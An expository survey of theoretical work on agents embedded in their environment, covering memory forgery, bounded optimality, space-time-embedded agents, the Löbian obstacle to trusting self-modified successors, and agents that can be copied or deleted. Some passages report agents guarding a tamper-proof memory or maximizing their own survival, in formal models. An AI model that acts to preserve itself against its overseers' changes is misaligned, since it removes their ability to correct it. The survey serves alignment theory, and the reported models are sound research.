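An agent with a clock could detect this trick, because the record is too short. Orseau and Ring therefore give the agent a clock it can trust, so that a forged history must have the right number of entries. They then ask how often an environment can still replace the memory without being detected. They argue, without full proofs, that the answer depends on what the agent wants.

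The prediction-seeking agent is easy to fool. It makes only a limited number of mistakes in a world where every observation is 0, or in one where every observation is 1, and a program can compute its actions in both worlds after some step T. A third environment can contain that program and a table of the agent's first T actions in each world. It can then write a complete history of either world, with exactly the actions the agent would have taken, and switch the agent's memory between the two histories on every step. The agent remembers seeing only 0s on one step and only 1s on the next, and its check never fails.

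The same trick works on the reward-seeking agent, because in some environments it stops exploring and its actions become computable. Extra exploration helps only partly, because to collect reward during an ever larger share of its life, the agent must still behave predictably most of the time in some environments. A forger that can identify those times can limit its forgeries to them.

The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can forge the agent's history only finitely many times, because no environment can keep predicting the agent's actions forever. If one could, there would be a second environment that responds the same way to the predicted action but differently to some other action. The agent would never try the other action and so never tell the two environments apart, which contradicts Orseau's earlier proof that it eventually does. They admit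 that this argument has a gap, because an environment might not need to predict the agent if it could turn a real history into a false one by a mechanical rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1. That rule fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but others might work.

An agent can defend its memory with encryption only if the environment gives it some way to write there, and many environments don't. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers a more favourable case, in which the agent also has a small memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent could keep secret keys there and use them to attach an authentication code to each record in its ordinary memory. Without the keys, the environment could not produce a matching code for a forged record. This seems a sensible design for a real machine, but it works by restoring the Cartesian boundary around a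 small part of the agent. Hibbard adds that the agent would then have a reason to protect that part.

### An environment where only random behaviour pays

AIXI always takes the same action after the same history, and in the Cartesian setting it loses nothing by this. Once the environment controls memory, a deterministic agent can do as badly as possible where a coin-flipper does well. Orseau and Ring prove this with a very simple environment:

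- On the first two steps it gives a reward of 0, sets the agent's memory to a fixed state m₀, and notes which action the agent takes on step 2.
- From step 3 on, if the agent repeats that action, the reward is 0 and the memory goes back to m₀.
- If the agent takes any other action, the reward is 1.

A deterministic agent finds m₀ in its memory on step 3, just as it did on step 2, so it takes the same action. It gets nothing, finds m₀ again, and repeats itself forever. An agent that picks uniformly among n actions avoids the forbidden one with probability 1 − 1/n on every step, and that is its long-run average reward. (Orseau and Ring print the figure as 1/n, but their environment pays for every action except one. The two figures agree when n = 2.)

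The deterministic agent fails because the environment resets its memory. If it could remember, it could try a second action, see that it earns reward, and keep taking it. The randomness also has to be real, because an ordinary random-number generator computes each number from a stored seed, and this environment would reset the seed along with the rest of the memory.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* compares Orseau and Ring's theorem to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who can predict the other wins every round, but no player can expect to win more than half the rounds against an opponent who flips a fair coin. Hibbard simulated players whose memory grew when they won and shrank when they lost. Eventually one player had all the memory and the other could never recover, unless both made random choices often enough.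 The threat in matching pennies is an opponent with more computing power, whereas Orseau and Ring's environment only has to store one action.

### Reasoning from a memory that may be false

The next agent knows that its memory may be false. It cannot even be sure how many steps it has lived through, so it has to ask which environments could have put it in its present memory state m, at any time. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring propose the probability

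ρ*(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σ_t γₜ

where w_q is the initial weight of environment q, the inner sum covers the steps t at which q produces the memory m, and Γ is the sum of all the discount weights. An environment gets more credit if it produces m often or early. The preference for early steps has no deeper justification. Some such preference is necessary because no one can spread probability evenly over infinitely many steps.

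Actions make this much harder. To choose an action, the agent has to simulate itself at the next step, with a new memory. That future self will not know what came before, so the agent has to simulate it from every past that could have led there. Each of those pasts depends in turn on what the agent would have chosen, which creates a regress. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely.

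For example, suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent finds 111 in its memory. One environment always sets the memory to 111, so it matches on every step and gets a factor of 1. A second starts with an empty memory and adds a 1 on each step, so it matches only on step 3 and gets 1/8. A third adds the agent's own action on each step. It also matches only on step 3, and only for one of the eight possible action sequences, so it gets 1/64. If all three started with equal weight, their probabilities would be about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. The first would usually start lower, because its program has to contain the whole memory, which takes many bits if the memory is long and irregular.

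The rule ignores what the agent knows about its own policy. An agent whose policy nearly always chooses 1 should give the third environment a probability much higher than 1/64. Orseau and Ring offer the rule as a workable choice and suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

### Russell's bounded optimality

All these agents still have unlimited computing power. For the companion paper, Orseau and Ring returned to a 1995 definition that accounts for computing time, from Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Russell and Subramanian begin by distinguishing the best action from the best program. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long, and it will lose on time.

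Their definition begins with a machine M. On each time step, M runs the agent's program for a fixed number of instructions, updates its internal state and sends out an action. If the program is still thinking, the action may be to do nothing. A program l running on M therefore has a definite score V(l, M, E) in each environment E, with all its delays included. Given a set of environments with probabilities p(E), the bounded-optimal program is the one that maximizes

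Σ_E p(E) · V(l, M, E)

The maximum is taken over programs that M can run, so some program always achieves it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result under tournament rules, even if nobody can identify it.

Russell and Subramanian work out easier cases, such as a machine that has to sort each piece of mail before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next piece arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure, because the 7-second one would finish too late to earn its higher reward.

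Orseau and Ring merge this definition with Legg's measure. Russell and Subramanian left the set of environments to the designer, and Legg's universal mixture can fill that place. A machine that allows t̃ steps of computation per interaction and has l̃ bits of memory determines which policies are possible. The l̃ bits have to hold both the program and its working memory. On each step, the current policy π reads the latest observation o and outputs an action a together with its successor π′. If it runs out of time, the machine uses default values. The value of π after history h is

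V(π, h) = Σ_(a,π′) π(a, π′ | o) · Σ_o′ ρ(o′ | h a) · [ γₜ u(h a o′) + V(π′, h a o′) ]

and the optimal agent is the initial policy with the highest value. Since π sees only one observation, anything it wants to remember has to go into the text of π′. Learning and self-modification are the same operation in this model. A program that remembers that a door is locked differs from its predecessor by a few bits.

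In 2011 the agent's own code calculated the values and chose the best successor. In the merged definition, the maximization happens once, outside the agent, and the best program may work in any way. No one can compute which program is best, but it is an ordinary program that runs within the limits.

### A policy that the environment may replace

The merged agent still has a private memory. In the next model, the space-embedded agent, both code and memory lie in the environment. Orseau and Ring set aside the time and memory limits for now. As in their 2011 model of overwritable code, an outside oracle runs the current policy π, which proposes a candidate π′ for the next policy, and the environment returns the policy π″ that the agent will actually have. Unlike in the 2011 model, a policy now includes the agent's memory.

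At first the agent and the environment also exchange an ordinary action and observation. But these are redundant. The environment can read everything in π′, so the agent can leave its action there, for example as a motor command in an agreed part of memory. The environment can write anything into π″, so a camera image can arrive in the same way. Without the separate messages, the value function becomes

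V(π, past) = Σ_π′ π(π′) · Σ_π″ ρ(π″ | past, π′) · [ γₜ u(past, π′, π″) + V(π″, (past, π′, π″)) ]

Here π(π′) is the probability that running π yields the candidate π′, and the past is the sequence of all policies and candidates so far, including π.

The agent can now make predictions about its own code, such as that engineers will install a new sensor next week along with the software to use it. AIXI and AIXItl cannot represent such an event, and the Gödel machine can do so only if someone adds a procedure for outsiders to submit new code with a proof that it is better.

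### No agent is as good as every other

An environment that contains an agent's code can also single out that agent for lower rewards. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. One agent is asymptotically as good as another if any shortfall in its average reward per step shrinks to zero in the long run.

Let π be any agent. Its initial code is a finite text, so some environment contains a copy of it. On the first step, this environment compares the copy with the code of the agent it has received. From then on, it gives a reward of 0 on every step if the two match and 1 if they differ. In this environment π has an average reward of 0 and every other agent has an average of 1, so the gap never shrinks. This proves the claim.

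The environment has to make its comparison at the start and store the result. If it checked again on every step, π could escape by changing one bit of its code. The environment compares program text rather than behaviour, so a second agent that behaves exactly like π but has one extra blank line in its program gets the full reward. As in the Simpleton Gambit, the environment only has to be able to read code.

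The theorem rules out an agent that does at least as well as every other agent in every environment. Some agent can still have the highest average over all environments, which is all that Orseau and Ring's own definition of the optimal agent requires. An environment that singles out π must contain a description of π. If the shortest description takes 100 bits, such environments have a combined weight of roughly 2^−100 in a universal mixture, so π loses almost nothing on average.

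### An agent that the environment computes

The space-embedded agent still has an oracle, so it can think for as long as it likes while the world waits. Orseau and Ring remove the oracle in three steps. In the last formula, π(π′) was the probability that the oracle, running π, would output π′. They first replace it with ρ′(π′ | past), the probability that the environment, operating on the bits of π, turns them into π′. The environment now produces both π′ and π″, one after the other, so a single probability can cover the pair. Finally, they call the pair the next state and write ρ for its probability. The result is the value of the space-time-embedded agent:

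V(past) = Σ_next ρ(next | past) · [ γₜ u(past, next) + V(past, next) ]

The optimal agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l̃ bits, with the highest V(π₁). Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, simplifies the utility function so that it depends only on the present state, then writes V(π₁) without recursion as the expected value of Σ γₜ u(πₜ).

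Actions disappear because they were one half of an exchange between two processes, and now there is only one. A robot can still flip a switch, but in the formula this is another change in the state of the world, which follows from earlier changes in the robot's memory. Orseau and Ring suggest replacing Hutter's two Turing machines with one that has several tapes. The agent is the contents of one tape, which the machine reads and writes like any other.

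The time limit t̃ disappears because the environment determines how much computing happens between one state and the next. If the program starts on a slow chip, the environment keeps changing while it computes. If its computation drains a battery, the next state reflects the lower charge. The program might also obtain a faster chip, and V includes the value of the consequences.

The initial program still needs a length limit, because without one the best program might be infinitely long. A longer program can always hold a larger table of prepared responses, so for every finite program there may be a longer one that does better. With a limit of l̃ bits there are fewer than 2^(l̃+1) candidates, so one of them must have the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only at the start, and afterwards the agent may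 grow to any size the environment allows. Hibbard notes that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

Orseau gave a plain version of the problem in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Given a realistic world and a block of memory on some computer or robot in it, the problem is to find the initial setting of those bits that leads to the best expected future, according to some measure of utility.

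### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three neighbours are on. These rules are enough to build a working computer inside the grid, and they produce gliders, small patterns that travel across it.

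In this example the agent starts as a square of l̃ cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits gives a square of 100 by 100. The cells around it may be in any state. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 on every step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one that keeps the heart intact longest on average, whether by building walls, moving away or some other means.

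Orseau and Ring give no numbers, but a simple case shows how the formula compares two squares. Suppose the heart has the same chance p of surviving each step, and use discount weights of 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which sum to 1. With probability p the heart survives the next step. The agent then earns 1 − γ and faces the same situation again, with all later weights smaller by a factor of γ. Therefore

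V = p · [ (1 − γ) + γV ], which gives V = (1 − γ)p / (1 − γp)

With γ = 0.9, a square with p = 0.90 has a value of 0.09/0.19, about 0.47, and a square with p = 0.99 has a value of 0.099/0.109, about 0.91. The last column gives their values with a longer horizon.

| Chance of surviving each step | Average steps survived | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
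| 0.99 | 99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The second heart lasts 11 times as long on average, but with γ = 0.9 its value is only about twice as high, because most of the weight falls on the first 10 or 20 steps. Orseau and Ring describe the best square as the one that maximizes the expected number of steps survived, which is only approximately right with a discount. For example, a heart that lasts forever with probability 0.2 and otherwise dies at once has an infinite average lifetime, but with γ = 0.9 its value is only 0.2, while a heart that certainly lasts 10 steps has a value of 0.65.

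The Game of Life is deterministic, so the chance p comes from ignorance of the surrounding cells, which ρ describes. Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway’s Game of Life*, asks how much a pattern could achieve under such ignorance. He imagines a mostly random grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells, in which a designer controls one corner of 10^20 by 10^20 and wants the whole grid to form a smiley face after 10^60 steps. A single stray cell can quickly change how a pattern develops, and no design can succeed in all surroundings. If the opposite corner contained the same pattern upside down and the rest of the grid were empty, the grid would stay symmetric forever and could not form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore asks for success in 99% of cases. The space-time value function is also an average, so it does not require a heart that survives everything.

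Orseau and Ring expect that a good square may have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently. Commenters on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* give a reason to doubt this. A random region soon settles into scattered debris that looks much the same everywhere. Nobody had fully proved that this debris can be cleared, but if it can, a designer could build the method into the initial pattern, which would then never need to learn anything. Similarly, the best protection for a heart might be a thick wall. The value function rewards survival by any means, so it selects an intelligent pattern only if ρ describes a world where intelligence improves the odds of survival.

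### Who chooses, and where the agent ends

In the space-time definition, the environment computes everything the agent does, and the maximization covers only the initial program. Orseau and Ring conclude that whoever writes that program makes the real choice, before the interaction begins. But the programmers are also part of the environment. If the description goes back far enough, the agent is a product of the world's initial conditions. One can then ask which environments are most likely to produce a given intelligent program. This question makes no sense for AIXI, which exists from the first step without any cause.

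With the same shift, the utility function u and the discount weights determine which program is best, but that program need not contain them. A square that protects its heart perfectly might have no part that represents survival. Russell and Subramanian had already treated utility as a statement of the designer's problem, which an agent may or may not store.

The agent's boundary is just as uncertain. Only the initial square is clearly the agent. After the first step, the heart may drift out of its original cells, and the agent's parts may mix with their surroundings. For later steps, Orseau and Ring describe πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function needs as input. That window can cover the entire environment, since the designer could, for example, ask for as many live cells as possible anywhere on the grid. Orseau and Ring leave open what identifies an agent, where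 its boundary lies, and what it means for it to live or die.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, also study agents that their environment computes, with the Game of Life as an example, but they draw a firmer boundary around the agent. They rely on influence in such a world travelling only between neighbouring cells. A cell's next state depends on itself and the 8 cells around it, and its state two steps later depends on the surrounding 24. Any finite region therefore has a definite border through which all outside influence must pass. They prove that if this border coincides with the region's inputs, the region behaves like an ordinary agent that receives observations and sends actions. They also prove that the size of the region's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. This recovers actions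 and observations from inside the world, but only for an agent that occupies a fixed set of cells, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent can move, spread or dissolve.

Orseau defended that freedom in the MIRI interview. He answered people who found the framework too general by saying that it can describe a stone as easily as an agent, and that a program spread over many computers and robots has no obvious boundary in reality either. He told those who found it too hard to use, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He also conceded that the traditional framework is often good enough. An agent of the AIXI type can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body and cut off its rewards, as long as its body, but not its brain, is part of the environment. The traditional framework fails only when something can damage or alter the brain. He expected this to be a constant danger for intelligent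 programs because other people will try to tamper with them.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that for narrow tasks their general definition may be a step backward from Russell's, since it hides the loop of action and observation that engineers reason about. It is also hard to use for designing a particular agent, because every number in the formula depends on ρ. They suggest treating ρ as a universal mixture adjusted for everything people know about the world, or simply as an accurate model of the world, but they supply neither and admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They mention only one feature of the real ρ, which they attribute partly to our skulls: it allows intelligent patterns to last through long stretches of space and time.

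## 2013 to 2025: what the space-time definition leaves unsolved

The space-time definition ranks initial programs by expected value, and any reasoning a program does about itself happens later, inside the environment. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue that the paradoxes of self-reference arise once an agent uses this definition to make choices. The definition alone seems to avoid them, because V(π₁) is a definite number even if no program can predict its own behaviour. But Orseau and Ring wrote that choosing the best initial program "precisely represents the goal" of people who want to build a general AI, and a self-improving machine faces the same choice whenever it considers a successor.

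AIXI assumes that its future selves will exist and will maximize the same expected utility. An agent that reasons with the space-time definition can't assume this, because its successor is part of the environment and the agent has to predict how that successor will behave.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares reduce the problem to a single choice, in which the agent receives one observation o and takes one action a. The action includes whatever the agent leaves in its own memory, so keeping its code and rewriting it are both actions. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory, but it may never be able to calculate its values.

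A fallback policy gives the agent a default action, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, looks for something better. It may be very clever, but the designers do not fully trust it, so it has to supply a formal proof with each suggestion. The proof must show that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

in some formal theory T, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works in much the same way.

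Now suppose that action a creates a successor with this same design, which checks its proofs in a theory T′. The successor makes observation o′ with probability P(o′). With probability P(∗) there is no working successor, perhaps because something destroys it first. The value of creating it is

EU(o, a) = P(∗) · EU∗ + Σ_o′ P(o′) · EU′(o′, a′)

where a′ is the action the successor takes after o′, and EU∗ is the expected utility if there is no successor.

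For example, suppose the parent's fallback action is worth 0.70. The successor has a 10% chance of being destroyed, which is worth 0, and if it survives, its own fallback policy is worth 0.80. If the successor always used its fallback, creating it would be worth 0.9 · 0.80 = 0.72, slightly more than 0.70. If it found an action worth 0.90, creating it would be worth 0.81. But if it took an action worth 0.50 because it had "proved" something false, creating it would be worth only 0.45, and the parent would have done better to take its own fallback action.

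The parent can try to rule out the bad case with the following argument:

1. The successor's fallback policy is good enough, since 0.72 is more than 0.70.
2. The successor departs from its fallback only if it has a proof in T′ that the new action is at least as good.
3. Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.

Creating the successor is therefore worth at least 0.72. The parent can establish step 1 from its model of the world and step 2 by reading the successor's code. The argument can fail at step 3, which is a claim about logic.

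### The Löbian obstacle

The natural choice is for the successor to use its parent's theory, so that T′ = T. Step 3 then requires T to prove, for every statement, that if T proves the statement, the statement is true. For the false statement 0 = 1, this amounts to proving that T contains no proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and so proves every statement.

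Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that T can prove "if T proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that T already proves. Here, T would already have to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as its fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

An agent that reasons in ZFC therefore cannot use this argument to justify a successor that reasons in ZFC, even an exact copy of itself. A human mathematician who reads the code can see that the copy is safe, but only because she believes that ZFC's theorems are true, which ZFC cannot prove. If she adds this belief to the agent's axioms, the resulting theory cannot prove that its own theorems are true either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

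Despite this obstacle, a parent can approve a successor that is a simple table listing an action for each observation, because it can check the entries one by one. But it cannot check a more intelligent successor this way, because it does not know what the successor will think of. It needs a general reason to trust the successor's proofs.

Gödel machines have the same difficulty. To make even a slight change to its proof searcher, a Gödel machine has to prove that the changed machine will earn at least as much as the unchanged one, and both will act on proofs that nobody has found yet. Fallenstein and Soares avoid half of this problem by making their fallback policies simple tables. A Gödel machine's fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, so even step 1 requires reasoning about future proofs. Schmidhuber's example of a machine that starts pressing a lever avoids the problem because the lever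 gives the maximum reward. The machine can prove, without knowing what it might discover later, that nothing would be better.

### The procrastination paradox

Removing the obstacle by letting the agent trust its successor's reasoning anyway can be dangerous. For example, consider an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice on the next step.

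The agent reasons as follows: "Suppose I wait. On the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good, meaning that the button will still be pressed eventually. My proofs are reliable, so the button gets pressed either way. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing." This meets the agent's standard for action, so it may wait. The same reasoning lets it wait again on every later step, so it could wait forever and never press the button.

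In the formal version, pressing the button has a utility of 1 and is the fallback action. The value of waiting is the value of whatever the same agent does next. If the agent's theory contains the claim that its own theorems are true, the three-step argument above proves that waiting is worth at least 1. Each proof relies on the next one, and no step requires the agent to press the button.

An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC cannot complete this proof, so it presses the button instead. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox, and a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this happened with a system by Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities in place of proofs. Its agents trusted themselves so much that they procrastinated in almost the same way.

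Orseau and Ring's value function cannot express this goal exactly. Its discount weights have a finite sum, so whatever happens after a late enough step makes almost no difference to the total. Pressing the button after a billion steps must then be worth nearly the same as never pressing it. The informal argument also fails with such a discount. If each step of delay reduces the button's value by 10%, an agent that trusts its successor can conclude only that waiting is worth at least 0.9, while pressing now is worth 1. But even with discounting, a theory that includes the claim that its own theorems are true is still inconsistent, and an agent could use it to prove that any action is acceptable.

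### Two partial solutions

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆. This reasoning is sound if one accepts an assumption slightly stronger than ZFC, one that mathematicians also commonly use to show that ZFC is consistent. But after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and cannot justify an eighth this way.

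Fallenstein had found a more promising construction in 2013, an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is consistent. The sequence has no last member, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. But the agent can trust its successor only about claims that something holds at every step, where a bounded calculation can check each step. An example is "the AI has not destroyed the world by step n", for every n.

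For such claims, consistency is enough. A false claim would fail at some particular step, and a finite calculation would reveal the failure. The successor's theory could prove that failure, so if it also proved the claim, it would contradict itself, which the parent has ruled out. "The button will be pressed at some step" does not have the required form, since no finite wait can show it to be false.

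A comparison of two infinite discounted sums does not appear to have the required form either, but Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it as a series of finite checks. The new action passes the check at step n if the discounted utility it has produced so far, plus the most it could still produce if utility were 1 on every later step, is at least what the fallback has produced by step n. The new action is at least as good overall exactly when it passes this check for every n. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an action that falls short by 0.01 overall must fail by the eighth step, because later steps have too little weight to make up the difference.

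The construction requires expected utilities that are exact fractions a program can calculate. AIXI's universal mixture does not qualify, because no program can compute its probabilities exactly. The construction also covers only modest rewrites that keep the agent's general design. Fallenstein and Soares regard neither solution as fully satisfactory and call the problem open.

None of this refutes Orseau and Ring's definition. V(π₁) ranks programs by what happens to them, and a program can have a high value without proving anything about its successors. If refusing safe rewrites leads to worse outcomes, a program that refuses them has a lower value than one that accepts them. The best program might use tables, rules of thumb or a method nobody has thought of. But the argument does show that the definition is little help to a designer who wants good reasons to trust a program, or to an agent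 that wants them for its successor. Both still need a theory of when to trust another reasoner.

It is less certain how far the problem extends beyond formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code, especially when a designer wants to be very confident. The button argument supports their view that the problem is wider, because it requires only an agent that trusts its successor too much. It does not show that an agent with moderate, fallible trust would fail the same way.

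### Writing a program for an unknown computer

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection, that the space-time definition is too general unless something constrains ρ, the distribution that describes how the world changes. If ρ is the plain universal mixture, which is the obvious choice and already worked for AIXI, the designer has to write a program without knowing anything about the computer that will run it.

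AIXI can start in complete ignorance because its reasoning takes place outside the environment. A space-time-embedded agent reasons inside the environment, so the environment's unknown laws also determine whether it can reason at all. One environment might run its code as the designer intended, another might reverse all the bits on every step, and a third might erase them. The program can't learn which environment it is in unless it already works there.

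The weights in the mixture make this worse. If it takes 500 bits to describe the designer's computer, environments containing that computer have only about 2^−500 of the weight of the simplest ones, so the program's behavior on that computer hardly affects its value. The best program is probably a pattern that happens to do well under very simple laws, and may not be intelligent in any ordinary sense.

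One repair keeps the mixture but penalizes each step on which the computer departs from its instructions. The designer lists the changes those instructions allow, lets the input register change freely because outside data arrives there, and multiplies the probability of any other change by some number p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.01, a history with one forbidden change keeps 1% of its weight, and a history with three keeps a millionth. Setting p to 0 would restore the Cartesian boundary, because nothing could tamper with the computer. With a small positive p, a good program can rely on its computer but can also discover that someone can rewrite it, or that it can rewrite itself in ways its designers never planned.

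*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* proposes a less arbitrary method. The designer writes a tentative model D of the world, including the computer, and chooses a learning time t. The new distribution is roughly the universal mixture after t steps of evidence that the world follows D. The agent's program starts after those t steps. Since D can describe things outside the computer, the utility function can refer to them directly instead of only to the agent's inputs.

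Suppose a lawful environment that always follows D has weight 2^−20, and a random one that follows D on each step with probability 1/2 has weight 2^−10. At first the random environment is about 1,000 times as likely. After 10 steps that agree with D, the two are equally likely, and after 30 the lawful one is about a million times as likely. But after any number of steps t, environments that follow D for exactly t steps and then depart from it still have some weight, so the agent never becomes completely certain that its computer will keep working.

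This gives a concrete form to Orseau and Ring's suggestion that ρ should be a universal mixture adjusted for what people know. It also raises the question of what choosing a program means in a world that already has a history. If the designer treats the program as evidence about that history, a program can score well for being typical of pleasant universes, even if it does nothing to make them pleasant. The designer could instead imagine inserting the program by a miracle that leaves the past unchanged, but then the definition favours programs that do badly when someone has predicted them. For instance, a predictor may put money in two boxes before the program starts, and put in much more if it expects the program to take only one. With the contents held fixed, taking both boxes always looks better, so the definition favours programs that take both, even though programs that take one end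 up with more money.

The post proposes looking for a program that is best given that the universe is the kind that produces it, but does not prove that any such program exists. The new distribution also does not limit the computing time of the environments in the mixture, so measuring a program's value could still take an enormous amount of computation.

### Interactivity and finite capacity

Lewandowski and colleagues point out that Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent with limited capacity should learn. In Lewandowski and colleagues' own model, the agent occupies a fixed set of cells, so its capacity stays finite, while the world around it is unbounded and can run any computation. They start from the "big world hypothesis", according to which an agent too small to learn a perfect solution should keep adapting instead of settling on one policy.

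To measure this, they propose a quantity called interactivity. It applies Kolmogorov complexity K to sequences, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can read y. An agent's behaviour is its sequence of observations and actions. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent's interactivity is high only if its future is complex but its past makes that future predictable. An agent that outputs 0 forever has almost none, because its future is simple. An agent that outputs 1,000 fresh coin flips also has almost none, because its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe whether or not its past is known.

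Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest interactivity an agent with capacity C can reach lies between αC and C, up to a constant, where α is some fraction below 1. For the upper limit, they note that interactivity cannot exceed K(future behaviour), and that an agent cannot generate behaviour much more complex than itself. For the lower limit, they describe an automaton that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search possible futures for one that is complex but predictable.

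The upper limit seems to need an extra condition, because behaviour includes observations, which can come from outside the agent. If a tiny automaton watches a screen that repeats the same million random bits, then after the first pass its next million observations are complex but fully predictable from its past. Its interactivity is therefore about a million bits, far above its capacity. The limit holds when the agent produces its own inputs.

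They also prove that an agent that stops learning cannot have the highest interactivity. For automata, however, "stops learning" means that the whole internal state freezes, including any memory of what just happened. An automaton that stores 1,000 random bits and replays them forever keeps changing its state and has high interactivity, although most people would not say it is still learning.

Since no program can compute K in general, the experiments use prediction errors instead. A policy produces a short run of actions, and two copies of a predictor forecast them. One copy stays frozen, while the other learns after each step. The interactivity score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. The policy therefore scores higher when its actions are new to the predictor but easy to learn.

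In the test, each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the policy's only input was its own previous action. The lookahead was 10 steps. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a neural network with up to 4 layers. Some networks were linear, and others used ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The linear networks maintained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. The ReLU networks lost theirs, and their actions showed no predictable pattern. The linear networks did slightly better with more width and a great deal better with more depth.

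The difference may be due more to the training method than to nonlinear networks in general. To improve the policy, the method must trace the effect of each change through 10 steps of up to 4 layers each, equivalent to a network up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make training unstable and may explain part of the ReLU networks' failure. The linear predictor may also have favoured policies whose actions follow linear patterns. The test had no outside world, so nothing in it could damage the network or change its code.

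## 2014: a model of agents that can be copied and deleted

Each value function so far follows a single agent, but an AI is software and can be copied. In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, Orseau (2014) extended AIXI's definition to agents that the environment can duplicate and delete. He wanted to study a puzzle about personal identity, which is whether you would still be you after a machine scanned your body, took it apart and rebuilt it somewhere else. Orseau turns this into a question about planning, where an agent's identity depends on which future observations it counts as its own. The new model is less general than Orseau and Ring's space-time definition, but it is much closer to AIXI because it keeps separate actions and observations.

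### Slots, copy sets and slot histories

A slot is a numbered memory space that is empty or holds one agent. It can represent a computer or a robot body. As in the 2011 models, an oracle outside the world runs every agent's program instantly. The environment can copy a slot's contents to other slots or delete them, but it cannot read or edit them. This rules out both the Simpleton Gambit, which requires an environment that reads code, and the forged memories of 2012.

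Each time step has three stages:

1. The agent in every occupied slot sends an action and updates its own memory.
2. For each occupied slot i, the environment chooses a copy set, which is the set of slots that will now hold a copy of what was in i. It makes all the copies at the same moment.
3. The environment sends an observation to every slot that is now occupied.

The copy set covers everything that can happen to an agent. An agent in slot 1 stays there if its copy set is {1}, moves to slot 5 if the set is {5}, and becomes two agents, in slots 1 and 3, if the set is {1, 3}. If the set is empty, the environment deletes the agent. The model treats staying put as a copy from a slot to itself, so it does not happen automatically. No slot can belong to two copy sets, since it would then need two different contents. Two agents can swap places because the environment makes all its copies in parallel.

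Copying happens before observation, so copies start with identical memories and can first differ in their next observation. Agents do not see slot numbers, copy sets or each other's actions, although the environment can include a slot number in an observation.

The contents of a slot always come from exactly one slot on the previous step, so every agent has a single line of ancestors. An agent's slot history is the sequence of slots along this line, and its interaction history contains the actions and observations along the same line. For example, an agent with the slot history (8, 2, 3, 3, 7) is now in slot 7, and its memory came from slot 8 through slots 2 and 3. If the environment had also copied it from slot 3 to slot 9 on the last step, the agent in slot 9 would remember the same past.

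The general definition lets an agent rewrite its memory at every step. For his value functions, Orseau considers only agents whose memory consists of their interaction history and a fixed policy. He also assumes that only one agent exists at the start, in slot 1, so all later agents descend from it.

### Agents that never meet

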